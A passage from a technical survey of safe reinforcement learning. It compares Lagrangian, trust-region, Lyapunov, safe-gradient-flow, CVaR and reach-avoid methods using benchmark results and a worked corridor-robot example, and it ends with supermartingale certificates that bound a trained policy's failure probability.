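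|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.09 | 0 |

The derivative term reacts at the second update, while the cost is still within the budget. The proportional term peaks together with the cost. The integral term peaks one update later and is still at 0.09 when the cost is back below the budget. Despite this lag, the integral term is needed because the other two vanish once the cost settles at the budget, and only the integral term can hold λ at the positive value that keeps the cost there.

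In the oscillator equation, the proportional term adds β ∇g ∇gᵀ to the damping matrix A, where β is the term's strength. The added matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so it can only increase the damping, and it doesn't change the points at which the system comes to rest. Stooke and colleagues have no comparable proof for a neural network that learns from noisy samples, and they leave a more rigorous analysis of the new terms to future work.

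Their experiments used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach goals or press buttons among hazards. Contact with a hazard adds to the cost, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. The robots ranged from a simple point to a four-legged machine with 12 joints. With the traditional update, costs oscillated or overshot in most environments. A proportional term removed most of the oscillation for the four-legged robot at cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. In four environments, with four runs per setting, it also reduced the total excess cost over training for every K_I below 0.1. With a large K_I, the traditional update could also suppress the oscillations, but λ then swung between extremes and the robot earned less reward. At a cost limit of 200, adding the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot and slowed the cost's rise towards the limit.

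Stooke and colleagues measured safety by how far the average cost exceeded its budget, which is a poor guide to the chance that an episode incurs no cost. If each step in contact costs 1, a budget of 200 lets the robot touch hazards during a fifth of every 1,000-step episode.

### Guarantees for averages

The primal-dual update does ensure that the average cost over a long run stays close to the budget. Every update raises λ by at least η_λ (C_k − b), where C_k is the cost of the k-th policy, because stopping λ at zero can only make it larger than this. Adding up K updates from λ = 0 and dividing by η_λ K gives

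average of C_k − b ≤ λ_K / (η_λ K).

So if λ stays bounded, the average excess shrinks in proportion to 1/K. In the corridor, λ never exceeds 53.2, so after 1,000 cycles the average failure probability is at most 0.0505. This bound assumes the true costs are known; estimated costs add a sampling error. The bound also does not apply to the last policy, which may well be the one with three fast steps.

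*Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) groups the theoretical results by the type of convergence they guarantee. Some early methods are guaranteed to converge only in the limit, with no rate. The theorem for a natural-policy-gradient method from 2020 covers the average over the run and assumes Slater's condition, exact gradients and a single constraint. Later theorems cover the last iterate, which is the policy that training returns.

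The difference matters to anyone who deploys a single policy. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that theorems about averages apply only to a policy drawn at random from all the stored ones, any of which may violate the constraint badly. They show that the latest policy of a standard primal-dual method can keep oscillating even in a constrained problem with only two actions.

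### Guarantees for the last policy

The obstacle is the tie in the corridor example, where policies with two and three fast steps are equally good at the optimal multiplier. Lu and colleagues break such ties with an entropy bonus, a small reward of weight τ for choosing actions unpredictably. With this bonus, each λ has exactly one best policy, and that policy's cost changes smoothly with λ.

In the corridor with τ = 0.002 and λ = 48.81, the unique best policy takes the last two steps fast and the eighth step fast with probability 0.15. This is almost exactly the policy from the linear program, and its failure probability is 0.05. If the designer rounds λ to 48.8, the failure probability rises only to 0.0503, whereas rounding the multiplier without the bonus gave a failure probability of 0.065. However, a larger τ makes the robot randomise at more steps, including steps where one speed is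 clearly better.

The simplest algorithm built on this idea is dual descent. It accurately solves the problem with the entropy bonus for the current λ, measures the cost of the resulting policy, adjusts λ, and repeats. It then solves the problem once more for the final λ and returns that policy. Solving the problem accurately for each λ takes a lot of computation, so Lu and colleagues also analyse a version with K policy updates per change of λ, which becomes an ordinary primal-dual method when K is 1.

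The last policy comes within ε of the optimal return and within ε of every constraint after enough evaluations of the policy gradient. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number that suffices grows as (1/ε)² for dual descent and as (1/ε)^(2 + 3/2^K) with K policy updates. The exponent is 3.5 for K = 1 and 2.375 for K = 3. This result needs a good initial policy, obtained by solving the first problem accurately. Without it, the exponent in the bound for the primal-dual method is 5. If we ignore constants, about 10⁴ evaluations suffice to reach ε = 0.01 with an exponent of 2, 10⁷ with 3.5 and 10¹⁰ with 5.

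Several earlier theorems have worse rates or assume that every state has a positive probability of being the starting state. Lu and colleagues don't need that assumption, which fails in the corridor because the robot always starts upright at the entrance. Their main results are for problems with finitely many states and actions. An extension covers policies whose log-probabilities are linear in a set of sufficiently expressive features, but the theory doesn't cover the usual kinds of neural networks.

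For neural networks, the available guarantees are weaker. Reward constrained policy optimisation (RCPO), a primal-dual method from 2018, has a theorem showing convergence to a locally optimal policy that meets the constraint. According to *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025), the theorem's assumptions include that every local optimum is feasible. This excludes by assumption the main danger, which is that training gets stuck at a policy that exceeds the budget.

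Even an ideal last-iterate convergence theorem guarantees the cost only to within ε. If the cost is the first-entry cost and the operator requires a failure probability of at most 0.05, the designer should therefore train with a budget of 0.05 − ε.

### Limiting each update

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and co-authors published in 2017, is designed to keep every policy within the budget during training. It predicts the cost of a new policy before adopting it, rather than learning a multiplier over many cycles.

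The prediction uses only data from the current policy π_k. The cost advantage of an action is the additional expected cost of taking that action now and following π_k afterwards, compared with following π_k throughout. The local model takes the cost of π_k and adds the cost advantages of the actions the new policy would choose, weighted by how often π_k visits each state. The prediction is inaccurate to the extent that the new policy visits different states.

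Suppose the corridor robot always goes slow, and a proposed update would make it go fast with probability 0.1 at every step. The local model predicts a failure probability of 0.0288, and the true value is 0.0286. For the always-fast policy, the model predicts 0.198, and the true value is 0.183. Because the model is more accurate for small changes, CPO limits the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new action probabilities. The policies within this limit form the trust region. With the common limit of 0.01, one update could raise the robot's probability of going fast from zero to about 0.01 if it changed every step equally.

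Within the trust region, CPO picks the policy with the highest predicted return among those whose predicted cost is within the budget. If no policy in the region meets the budget, it takes a recovery step, which reduces the cost as much as possible and ignores the reward.

The theoretical guarantee is a bound on the violation after each update. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong restate the underlying inequality for a general reward or cost function. The true value differs from the local model's prediction by at most

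4γ A_max D_max / (1 − γ)²,

where A_max is the largest advantage in absolute value and D_max is the largest KL divergence in any state. So a policy with a predicted cost of at most b has a true cost of at most b plus this error. CPO's own theorem uses the average divergence instead of the largest one, but its error also grows with 1/(1 − γ)².

This error can be larger than any possible cost. With γ = 0.99, a divergence of 0.01 and an advantage of 1, the error is 396, but if the cost per step is at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100. The bound then excludes nothing. It explains why smaller updates are safer, but it doesn't certify any particular policy. The implementation also estimates the costs from samples and replaces the local model with a linear approximation, which adds errors that the theorem doesn't cover. Stooke and colleagues report that simple Lagrangian methods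 performed at least as well as CPO in an earlier comparison on Safety Gym.

### Smaller steps towards zero cost

CPO's recovery steps can also destroy useful behaviour. Wagner and colleagues prove this with a small example. From the starting state, the agent can move to a second state, where one action is safe and leads to a reward and another may incur a cost. The best policy is to go to the second state and always take the safe action there. When the budget is zero and the initial policy takes every action with some positive probability, CPO reduces the cost partly by avoiding the second state, and its updates can never make the agent more likely to go there. If the agent initially goes there half the time, it can never earn more than half the best return.

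Their alternative, safety-biased trust region policy optimisation (SB-TRPO), requires each update to achieve only a fraction β of the largest cost reduction possible within the trust region, and uses the remaining freedom to increase the reward. In practice, it computes the best step for the reward and the best step for the cost, then mixes them. Suppose the reward step would raise the cost by 1 and the cost step would lower it by 2. With β = 0.75, the update has to lower the cost by 1.5, so it combines one sixth of the reward step with five sixths of the cost step.

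For finite MDPs and ideal updates, Wagner and colleagues prove that the cost of the successive policies converges to the lowest attainable value. If β is below 1, the return also converges to the highest attainable among policies with that cost. These results hold for the policies themselves, not just their average, but the theorem gives no convergence rate. For the practical algorithm, they prove only that a sufficiently small step with exact gradients lowers the cost, and that it doesn't lower the return if the two objectives don't conflict too strongly. In one task, policies that had almost reached zero cost sometimes became temporarily unsafe again.

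Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler (2026), in *SafeMPO*, also improve safety gradually instead of forcing the policy into the feasible set (the set of policies that meet the constraints) at once. Their method first solves an auxiliary problem that isn't restricted to what a neural network can represent, and whose solution is guaranteed to move closer to the feasible set. It then trains the network to imitate that solution. They prove that this class of methods converges to the feasible set. They say the approach makes training more stable early on, when the constraint boundaries are still unknown, and that even the simplest algorithm from their theory matches or beats highly tuned baselines. The convergence guarantee applies only in the long run, so it doesn't bound the failure probability of a policy taken from training at a given time.

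### A budget for every state

Lyapunov-based methods, which Chow and co-authors developed in papers from 2018 and 2019, turn the single budget for the whole episode into a condition on each state. They use a non-negative function L of the state, with L at most b at the start. In every state, the policy must satisfy

expected cost of this step + expected value of L at the next state ≤ L at this state.

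Applying this inequality repeatedly along the trajectory shows that the total expected cost is at most b. One can think of L(s) as the budget remaining in state s. The name comes from control theory, where Lyapunov functions prove stability because their value can't increase.

A designer can build L from a policy that is already safe. In the corridor, the always-slow policy has a failure probability of 0.010 and leaves 0.040 of the budget unused. Dividing that 0.040 evenly over the policy's expected 9.955 steps gives each step an allowance of 0.0040. L is then the always-slow policy's remaining failure probability plus the allowances for the steps still to come. The best policy that meets the condition goes fast with probability 0.22 at the first step and 0.21 at the last. Its failure probability is exactly 0.05 and its return is 11.80, compared with the optimum of 11.95.

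The loss occurs because this L spreads the risk evenly, while the optimal policy takes it at the end. Rebuilding L from the new policy doesn't help, because that policy has used up the whole budget. Nothing is left to distribute, so the robot can only become slower from then on. A better initial distribution of the budget would avoid the loss, but finding it is about as hard as solving the original problem.

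When L is exact and the first policy is safe, every later policy stays within the budget. This guarantee is stronger than CPO's, which bounds the violation. With neural networks, the algorithm has to estimate L, so it meets the budget only approximately. Stooke and colleagues describe the algorithm's experimental gains over Lagrangian methods as mixed, and say that it takes considerable effort to implement and lacks clear guidance for tuning.

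### Results on Safety-Gymnasium

*Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) is a maintained and extended version of Safety Gym, and many recent papers use it. Its tables compare algorithms by average return and average cost. Wagner and colleagues also report the fraction of episodes without a violation, which is an estimate of the safety probability.

The experiments used seven tasks. In five of them, a simulated point robot or car circles within boundaries, pushes a box or reaches goals among hazards, all at the most difficult level. In the other two, a hopping or swimming robot has to stay below a speed limit. Each method trained for 20 million time steps with five random seeds and a cost budget of zero. The table shows the averages for the point robot's goal task. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian are primal-dual methods, and C-TRPO is a variant of CPO whose trust region contains only safe policies.

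| Method | Return | Cost | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 17 | 79% |
| PID Lagrangian | −2.3 | 17 | 81% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |
| C-TRPO | −2.5 | 8.7 | 88% |

Part of the reward depends on movement towards the goal, so a negative return means that the robot achieved little or moved away, and the safest policies here were mostly useless. On the four tasks with goals or boxes, none of the 11 methods reached 95 percent safety, even by giving up all reward. SB-TRPO reached it on the other three tasks, with 99 percent for the circling car, 98 percent for the swimmer and close to 100 percent for the hopper, and earned a positive return on each.

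The comparison probably favours SB-TRPO somewhat. Wagner and colleagues chose β after a small search but used default settings for the other methods. Traditional Lagrangian methods are also poorly suited to a budget of zero. Since the cost is never negative, λ can rise but never fall, so a few early violations can leave the policy too cautious for the rest of training.

Some runs were repeated with a cost limit of 15 to test the effect of a looser budget, though this is still below the benchmark's usual limit of 25.

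| Method and task | Without a violation, limit 0 | Without a violation, limit 15 |
|---|---|---|
| CPO, circling car | 99% | 54% |
| CPO, point robot to goal | 86% | 69% |
| CPO, swimmer | 99% | 0.1% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, circling car | 81% | 44% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, point robot to goal | 79% | 82% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, swimmer | 33% | 0% |

With the looser limit, the swimmer broke the speed limit in almost every episode. Chen and colleagues' objection that a cost budget can allow a violation in every trajectory therefore applies in practice as well as in theory.

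### Reading a mean cost as a failure probability

A lower average cost doesn't always mean fewer failures. In the swimmer task with a cost limit of zero, SB-TRPO had an average cost of 0.87 and violations in 2 percent of episodes. CUP, which projects each policy update onto an estimated feasible set, had an average cost of 0.14 but violations in 10 percent of episodes. SB-TRPO's failures were rare but long, with a cost of roughly 40 per failed episode, compared with between 1 and 2 for CUP. SB-TRPO is the better choice here for an operator who wants to avoid any violation, despite its higher average cost.

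If every violation has a cost of at least 1, the union bound implies that an agent with an average cost of 0.03 per episode is safe in at least 97 percent of episodes, apart from sampling error. An average of 1 or more gives no guarantee, and most published results on the harder tasks are in that range. A reader who needs a failure probability has to ask for the per-episode costs and count the episodes with a cost above zero.

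The published fractions are only estimates. Wagner and colleagues average over the last 50 episodes of training for each seed, but a policy that violates the constraint in 5 percent of episodes has about an 8 percent chance of completing 50 episodes without a violation. The results also vary between seeds. TRPO-Lagrangian's 81 percent for the circling car has a standard deviation of 26 percentage points, so the average is a poor guide to the single policy someone would deploy.

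Reducing failures further also becomes harder as they become rarer. Some methods learn a feasibility function, which indicates the states from which the policy can remain safe. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* that the bound on this function's error grows as the proportion of violations in the data shrinks. A safer policy therefore produces worse data for learning about safety, which can make the next policy less safe. Estimating the failure probability by counting failures has the same difficulty. With 1,000 episodes, the typical error is about 14 percent of the true probability when that probability is 0.05, but about 100 percent when it is 0.001.

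## Training directly on the safety probability

A designer can also drop the cumulative cost and train directly on the safety probability. A gradient method must then estimate how this probability changes when the policy's weights θ change slightly, even though the transition probabilities are unknown.

### Scoring each trajectory

Let G be 1 if a trajectory stays in the safe set throughout and 0 otherwise, so that the safety probability is E[G]. The probability of a trajectory is a product of action probabilities, which depend on θ, and transition probabilities, which don't. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and differentiating removes every term without θ. What remains is the trajectory's score, Σ_t ∇ log π_θ(A_t | S_t), which measures how much more likely the trajectory becomes, in relative terms, as θ changes. It follows that

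∇P(safe) = E[G · Σ_t ∇ log π_θ(A_t | S_t)].

This is the likelihood-ratio identity. To estimate the gradient, the algorithm runs the policy, computes the score of each trajectory, replaces the scores of failed trajectories with zero, and takes the average.

Suppose the corridor robot goes fast with the same probability q at every step, and q is currently 0.5. Each fast step then adds 2 to the score and each slow step subtracts 2. The scores average zero over all crossings. Crossings with many fast steps fail more often, so counting the scores of failed crossings as zero lowers the average to −0.173. Raising q by 0.01 therefore lowers the safety probability by about 0.0017.

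The gradient estimate from a single crossing is very noisy, with a standard deviation of 6.0. The robot has to cross about 1,200 times before the standard error is as small as the gradient itself.

### Two safe policy gradients

Chen and colleagues call this estimate SPG-REINFORCE, combining "safe policy gradient" with the name of REINFORCE, a classic algorithm that multiplies scores by returns. The ordinary policy gradient credits an action only with the rewards that come after it. This doesn't work for a safety probability, because no later action can make a failed episode safe. G therefore multiplies the scores of all the actions, and a failed episode contributes nothing to the update, however long it stayed safe.

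The second estimate, SPG-Actor-Critic, splits G into two factors for each action. The first indicates whether the agent has been safe so far, and the second whether it stays safe afterwards. The algorithm replaces the second factor with the probability of staying safe given the current state and action, which the dynamic programming recursion also uses to compare actions. Here the transition probabilities are unknown, so a second learned function, the critic, estimates this probability. With this replacement, a robot that falls on its eighth step still contributes to the update.

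Chen and colleagues prove that this replacement doesn't increase the variance of the weights on the scores. Their theorem leaves out the scores, so they present the lower variance of the full gradient estimate as an intuition. Leaving out the scores makes a large difference in the corridor.

| Weight on each step's score | Standard deviation for one crossing |
|---|---|
| 1 if the crossing was safe, otherwise 0 (SPG-REINFORCE) | 6.0 |
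| Probability of staying safe after the chosen action (SPG-Actor-Critic) | 5.8 |
| As in the first row, minus 0.9 | 1.4 |
| As in the second row, minus the probability before the choice | 0.03 |

A perfect critic alone barely reduces the noise, because most of it comes from scores of about +6 or −6 with a weight close to 1. The last two rows subtract a baseline from the weight. Mestres and colleagues show that a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as it depends only on what happened before the action. In the last row, the weight measures how much safer or riskier the chosen speed is than the policy's usual choice, and almost all the noise disappears. The critic must then be accurate enough to distinguish a survival probability of 0.98 from one of 0.999, and it has to learn the difference from the same few falls.

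### Experiments against cumulative constraints

Chen and colleagues combine either gradient with the usual update of the multiplier λ. With δ = 0.05, λ rises by 0.95 η_λ after a failed episode and falls by 0.05 η_λ after a safe one, so 19 safe episodes cancel one failure. In their navigation task with five obstacles, the average safety over the run converged to the required 0.95 within 250,000 episodes. λ settled near 20 with SPG-REINFORCE and near 10 with SPG-Actor-Critic, which also converged faster and varied less across five runs. At their step size of η_λ = 0.002, raising λ from 0 to 20 takes at least 10,500 failed episodes.

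The critic in this task was a smooth function of the distance to the nearest obstacle, with two learned parameters. It helps only if it uses the distance after the move, because a weight that depends only on the current position averages out, as a baseline does.

The second test used a simulated lunar lander that had to keep its speed below 0.9 throughout the descent. Chen and colleagues trained each method ten times with a safety target of 95 percent and tested every policy on 200 landings. Without a constraint, 84.3 percent of the landings stayed within the limit. A cumulative constraint raised this to 89.0 percent, SPG-REINFORCE to 93.3 percent and SPG-Actor-Critic to 95.3 percent. Only the last method met the target on average, and its return was close to that of the unconstrained lander.

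The third test used the first-level goal tasks of Safety Gym, which are easier than the ones in Wagner and colleagues' comparison.

| Training method | Point robot, return | Point robot, safety | Car, return | Car, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 14.8 | 80.6% ± 14.0 | 17.7 | 79.9% ± 39.9 |
| Cumulative constraint | 5.6 | 89.4% ± 14.4 | 7.9 | 89.4% ± 29.8 |
| SPG-Actor-Critic | 6.8 | 94.3% ± 5.3 | 14.6 | 99.1% ± 2.0 |

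SPG-Actor-Critic was safer and earned more reward than the cumulative constraint in each task. For the car, a mean of 79.9 with a standard deviation of 39.9 would arise if one result in five were zero and the rest were close to 100, and the figures for the cumulative constraint are consistent with one zero in ten. The direct method may therefore have done better with the car mainly by avoiding complete failures.

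The value of these results as a comparison of the two formulations also depends on the threshold for the cumulative constraint. To guarantee a 95 percent probability of a safe landing over 1,000 steps by the union bound, the lander would have to be within the limit for 99.995 percent of the steps on average. A cumulative constraint that requires an average of only 95 percent is weaker than a 95 percent probability of a safe landing.

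As with other primal-dual methods, the convergence theorems apply to averages over all the policies of a long run, not to the last policy. If every policy update nearly maximises the Lagrangian, the average safety probability is at least 1 − δ and the average return is close to or above the optimum. In the experiments, Chen and colleagues took only one gradient step per update of λ.

### Whether the gradient was new

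Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022) presented the formula in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning* as, to their knowledge, the first explicit gradient for probabilistic constraints. Earlier work had replaced the constraint with a bound or approximated its gradient. Mestres and colleagues, by contrast, derived the formula in a few lines from the likelihood-ratio method, for which they cited a 1990 article by Peter Glynn. The method works for any bounded function of the trajectory, including an indicator of safety.

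Mestres and colleagues are right about the mathematics. The formula even follows from the ordinary policy gradient theorem if one adds the failure flag to the state and gives a reward of 1 at the end when the agent never failed. The 2022 paper derives it less directly, through a recursion from one time step to the next. Its contribution was to state the formula for safe reinforcement learning, where many researchers had treated the missing gradient as a reason to use cumulative costs. The later actor-critic version and the experiments made it a usable method.

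### When failures are rare

A baseline of 1 gives every safe trajectory a weight of 0 and every failed one a weight of −1. The gradient estimate is still correct on average, but only the failed trajectories contribute to it. With a failure probability of 0.001, a batch of 1,000 trajectories contains one failure on average, and none with probability 0.37. The training algorithm can't learn which actions to avoid from a batch without failures, although such a batch is useful evidence about the safety of a finished policy.

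The multiplier has the same problem. If the budget is 0.001 and the policy's true failure probability is twice that, 14 percent of such batches contain no failure, and λ falls after each of them. A batch with 100 failures would give a usable signal, but collecting one takes 100,000 episodes at a failure probability of 0.001. The entire training run for the humanoid's squatting task contained the equivalent of about 1.2 million full episodes, enough for 12 such updates.

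This probably contributes to the stalled learning that Mestres and colleagues saw when they trained on the safety probability. A critic can help because it learns from near misses in similar states, and a cost that rises towards the boundary of the safe set provides a training signal before any failure occurs. Both methods make up for the lack of observed failures by assuming which safe states are close to failure.

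### Safe gradient flow

Primal-dual training pays for failures with a multiplier that reacts afterwards. Robust safe gradient flow, the method of Mestres and colleagues, instead chooses each update so that the constraint should still hold after it. Let V₀ be the negative of the return and V₁ the failure probability minus δ, so that a policy is acceptable when V₁ ≤ 0. At each update the algorithm finds the direction ξ that

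minimises ½‖ξ + ∇V₀‖² subject to α V₁ + ∇V₁ · ξ + (β/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0,

and then moves the weights by hξ, where h is the step size. The objective asks for a direction as close as possible to the one that improves the return fastest. In the constraint, α V₁ is the part of the unused budget that the update may spend, ∇V₁ · ξ is the predicted change in the failure probability, and the last term leaves room for the curvature that a linear prediction misses. The permitted directions form a ball, and the solution, which has a closed formula, is the point of that ball nearest to −∇V₀.

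For the robot with a single probability q of going fast, the failure probability reaches the budget of 0.05 at q = 0.217. With α = β = 1 and h = 0.5, training starts at q = 0.1, where the failure probability is 0.029. A plain gradient step with this step size would push q beyond 1. The constrained update moves q to 0.146, and the next three updates move it to 0.176, 0.195 and 0.205. The failure probability rises to 0.037, 0.043, 0.046 and 0.048, approaching the budget without crossing it. The theory guarantees this behaviour when the algorithm knows V₁ and the gradients exactly, the first policy is safe and the steps are small enough.

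*Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) introduced an earlier version of this method for limits on expected cumulative cost. They point out that the update looks like a primal-dual step whose multiplier and step size are recalculated at every update. The multiplier therefore doesn't have to build up from zero, as it did under the traditional update, where that delay made the corridor robot go fast for four cycles.

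That paper also gives a rule for how many episodes to collect. If there are enough episodes for the current margin, the next policy is safe with at least a chosen probability. Otherwise, the algorithm collects more. The margin consists mainly of the unused budget and the size of the step. The required number of episodes grows with the inverse square of the margin, so a margin ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many episodes. Since the best policy usually uses its whole budget, the guarantee requires the most episodes when training gets close to that policy.

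### The bound during training

The 2026 version allows biased estimates, which PPO and most other modern algorithms produce. If the first policy is safe, the theorem guarantees with high probability that no policy during the chosen number of updates exceeds the constraint by more than

ζ + ε + (√d ζ′ + ε)² / (2α(β − L h)).

Here ζ is the largest possible bias in the estimate of V₁, ζ′ the largest bias in any component of its gradient, ε the permitted sampling error, d the number of weights in the policy, and L a limit on how quickly the gradient of V₁ can change. Running more episodes reduces ε but not the bias. A designer who can calculate this margin can subtract it from the budget in advance.

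The theorem requires at least 2B² ln(4/δ̄)/ε² episodes per update, where B bounds the estimate of V₁ from one episode and δ̄ is the probability that the estimates in one update are off by more than the theorem allows. With B = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ̄ = 0.01, this is about 120,000 episodes, and the overall confidence that the theorem guarantees falls to zero after 100 updates. Lowering δ̄ to 0.000001 keeps that confidence at 99 percent for 10,000 updates and raises the requirement only to about 304,000 episodes.

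A second requirement, for the gradient, calls for far more episodes because it grows with d. The two inner layers of the squatting policy's network contain 163,840 weights. If each component of the gradient estimate is at most 1 in size, the theorem requires roughly 60 billion episodes per update.

In the experiments, 4,096 simulated humanoids each ran for 24 steps, or about half a second, between updates. Together they produced as many steps as 197 full episodes. The estimate of V₁ is biased partly because it ignores any cost after each half-second segment ends.

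The settings used in the experiments weaken the guarantee further. The humanoid tasks used α = 0.00002 and β = 1, which make the last term of the bound at least 2.5 when ε = 0.01, even without any bias, whereas the humanoid was allowed only about 0.02 discounted unsafe steps per episode. If the first policy is unsafe, the theorem guarantees that the violation is multiplied by 1 − αh at each update, apart from the same margin. Over the roughly 6,000 updates of the squatting run, this guarantees a reduction of only 6 percent. With the drone's α of 0.1, the violation is guaranteed to halve every 46 updates, again apart from the margin.

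### Humanoid and drone

The practical algorithm runs a normal PPO update and then checks whether the resulting change in the weights satisfies the constraint. It keeps the change if so and otherwise replaces it with the nearest permitted one. If no change is permitted, the algorithm only reduces the estimated violation.

With this method, a Unitree G1 humanoid learned to walk with far fewer violations than under plain PPO and eventually earned a similar reward. In the squatting task, which Mestres and colleagues trained with five random seeds, the method had a smaller fraction of episodes with at least one violation than either CPO or PPO-Lagrangian. Its reward was higher than CPO's and almost the same as PPO-Lagrangian's.

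The drone, a small Crazyflie, had to fly to a target that changed every five seconds while some obstacles moved at random and others came towards it. The drone counted as unsafe within 0.1 m of an obstacle or the edge of the arena. Plain PPO had penalties for entering this margin and for being on course to enter it within half a second, but its higher return came with more violations. Safe gradient flow kept the violation rate low throughout training. Both robots then ran the learned policies on hardware without further training, and the drone avoided two approaching obstacles. These runs are demonstrations and don't measure a failure rate.

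Mestres and colleagues acknowledge several gaps between their theory and their experiments. Besides using too few episodes, they violated the step-size condition, had no tight estimates of the biases, and changed the height limit for crawling during training. For the drone's 1,000 decisions per episode, the discounted cost used in training gives a bound above 100 on the failure probability. The experiments are good evidence that the update rule works better than several alternatives, but the theorems don't explain the low violation rates measured in them.

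### Limiting the worst tail

Another way to control rare failures is to limit the average cost of the worst episodes. For a cost Z per episode, the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level δ is the mean of Z over the worst fraction δ of episodes. One can calculate it as

CVaR_δ(Z) = min over ν of { ν + E[max(0, Z − ν)] / δ }.

For a fixed ν, this is the expectation of a function of the trajectory, so the likelihood-ratio gradient applies again. Chow and co-authors used such constraints in a 2017 article on percentile risk, and the framework of Mestres and colleagues covers these constraints too.

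The limit on the tail implies a limit on a probability:

if CVaR_δ(Z) ≤ b, then P(Z > b) ≤ δ.

If more than a fraction δ of the episodes had costs above b, then every episode in the worst fraction δ would have a cost above b, so their average cost would also exceed b.

For a count of unsafe steps, a CVaR constraint gains nothing over the union bound. To guarantee no unsafe steps with probability 1 − δ, the CVaR must be below 1. The worst fraction δ of episodes then contains every failed episode, so its mean is the expected number of unsafe steps divided by δ. This expected number must therefore be below δ, which is the same condition the union bound gives.

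CVaR is more useful with a graded cost. Let Z be how far the robot intrudes into a person's space at its worst moment, with remaining clearance counted as negative. A limit of 0 on CVaR at level 0.05 then guarantees a failure probability of at most 0.05, and near misses provide a training signal even when nothing fails. The condition is still stricter than necessary. Suppose a robot intrudes by 0.5 m in 2 percent of episodes and keeps a clearance of 0.2 m in the next-worst 3 percent. Its average over the worst 5 percent is 0.08 m, so it violates the constraint although it fails in only 2 percent of episodes. Estimation also takes many episodes when δ is small, because at a level of 0.001 only one episode in 1,000 falls in the tail.

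### Budgets that every trajectory must respect

Sauté RL (Sootla et al., 2022) is designed to keep costs within a budget in every episode. It adds the remaining budget to the state and subtracts each cost as it occurs. Once the budget is below zero, the agent receives a large penalty in place of its normal reward. Because the policy takes the remaining budget as an input, the agent can take risks early and become careful later. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train the policy.

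In the corridor, no policy can guarantee zero falls, since even a slow step carries a 0.001 risk of falling. An infinite penalty for a fall would therefore make all policies equally bad. If the penalty is finite, the method reduces to choosing a fixed value for it.

A budget of this kind works for quantities the agent controls. If the fall probabilities are known, the designer can count 0.001 for each slow step and 0.02 for each fast one, and allow a total of 0.05 per crossing. The robot then takes exactly two fast steps, for a total of 0.048. By the union bound, its failure probability can't exceed 0.05. The robot is certain to stay within the budget but may still fall, and the bound depends on correct risk figures for each action.

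### Reaching a target at minimum cost

The methods so far maximise a return and limit failure, so an agent may still do best by staying where it is. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires that, with probability at least p, the agent reaches a target without entering an unsafe set, and minimises expected cost among the policies that meet this requirement. The paper's example is a warehouse vehicle that must get to a loading dock without hitting a worker and use as little battery as possible. From states where no policy can achieve p, the agent maximises its probability of reaching the target safely.

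The reach-avoid recursion gives a learning algorithm almost no signal until the agent first arrives at the target. Pan and colleagues replace it with

V(x) = max{ h(x), min{ g(x), γ E[V(next state)] } }.

For some M > 0, the function h equals M in unsafe states and −M elsewhere. In the target, g equals −M, and elsewhere it is positive. The designer can make g vary, for example with distance to the target, to provide an earlier signal. For γ < 1 and a fixed policy, the equation has exactly one bounded solution. Pan and colleagues prove that wherever V(x) is negative, the probability of success from x is at least −V(x)/M.

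The discount factor makes this bound loose. The always-slow corridor robot succeeds with probability 0.990, but with γ = 0.99 the bound is 0.886, which is too low to show that the robot meets a requirement of 0.95. With γ = 0.999, the bound is 0.970, which is high enough. In a corridor of 100 steps, the robot would succeed with probability 0.905, but the bound with γ = 0.99 would be 0.27.

To compensate, Pan and colleagues divide by the average of γ^T over successful trajectories, where T is the arrival time. In the ten-step corridor, this gives 0.980, close to the true value. But the correction is approximate, so the result is no longer a guaranteed lower bound. They prove that their algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy for this surrogate objective, which may differ from the original problem. In simulated control tasks, they report lower costs and higher success rates than earlier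 methods. Because a neural network only approximates V, even the uncorrected bound doesn't certify a trained policy without a separate check.

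## Bounding the failure probability of a trained policy

Training rarely produces a proven bound on the policy's failure probability. However, the policy is fixed once training ends, which makes the problem much simpler. The probability of each next state then depends only on the current state, so the MDP becomes a Markov chain. An operator can bound this chain's failure probability without knowing which algorithm trained the policy or whether that algorithm converged. The bound can come from a mathematical proof, which requires the transition probabilities, or from a statistical test, which requires trial runs.

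### Certificates

A certificate is a function B that gives every state a non-negative number. It must be at least 1 in every unsafe state, and from every safe state x its expected value must not increase in one step:

E[B(S_{t+1}) | S_t = x] ≤ B(x).

If B meets these conditions, a trajectory that starts in x₀ enters the unsafe set with probability at most B(x₀).

To prove this, freeze each trajectory at the moment it first enters the unsafe set, and let M_t be the value of B at time t along the frozen trajectory. M_t can't increase in expectation. Before entry the condition on B prevents it, and after entry M_t is constant. Probability theorists call such a process a supermartingale. It follows that E[M_T] ≤ B(x₀) for every T. But M_T is at least 1 on every trajectory that has failed by time T and at least 0 on all the others, so E[M_T] is at least the failure probability. Therefore

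P(failure by time T) ≤ B(x₀).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on T, so the bound also holds without a time limit.

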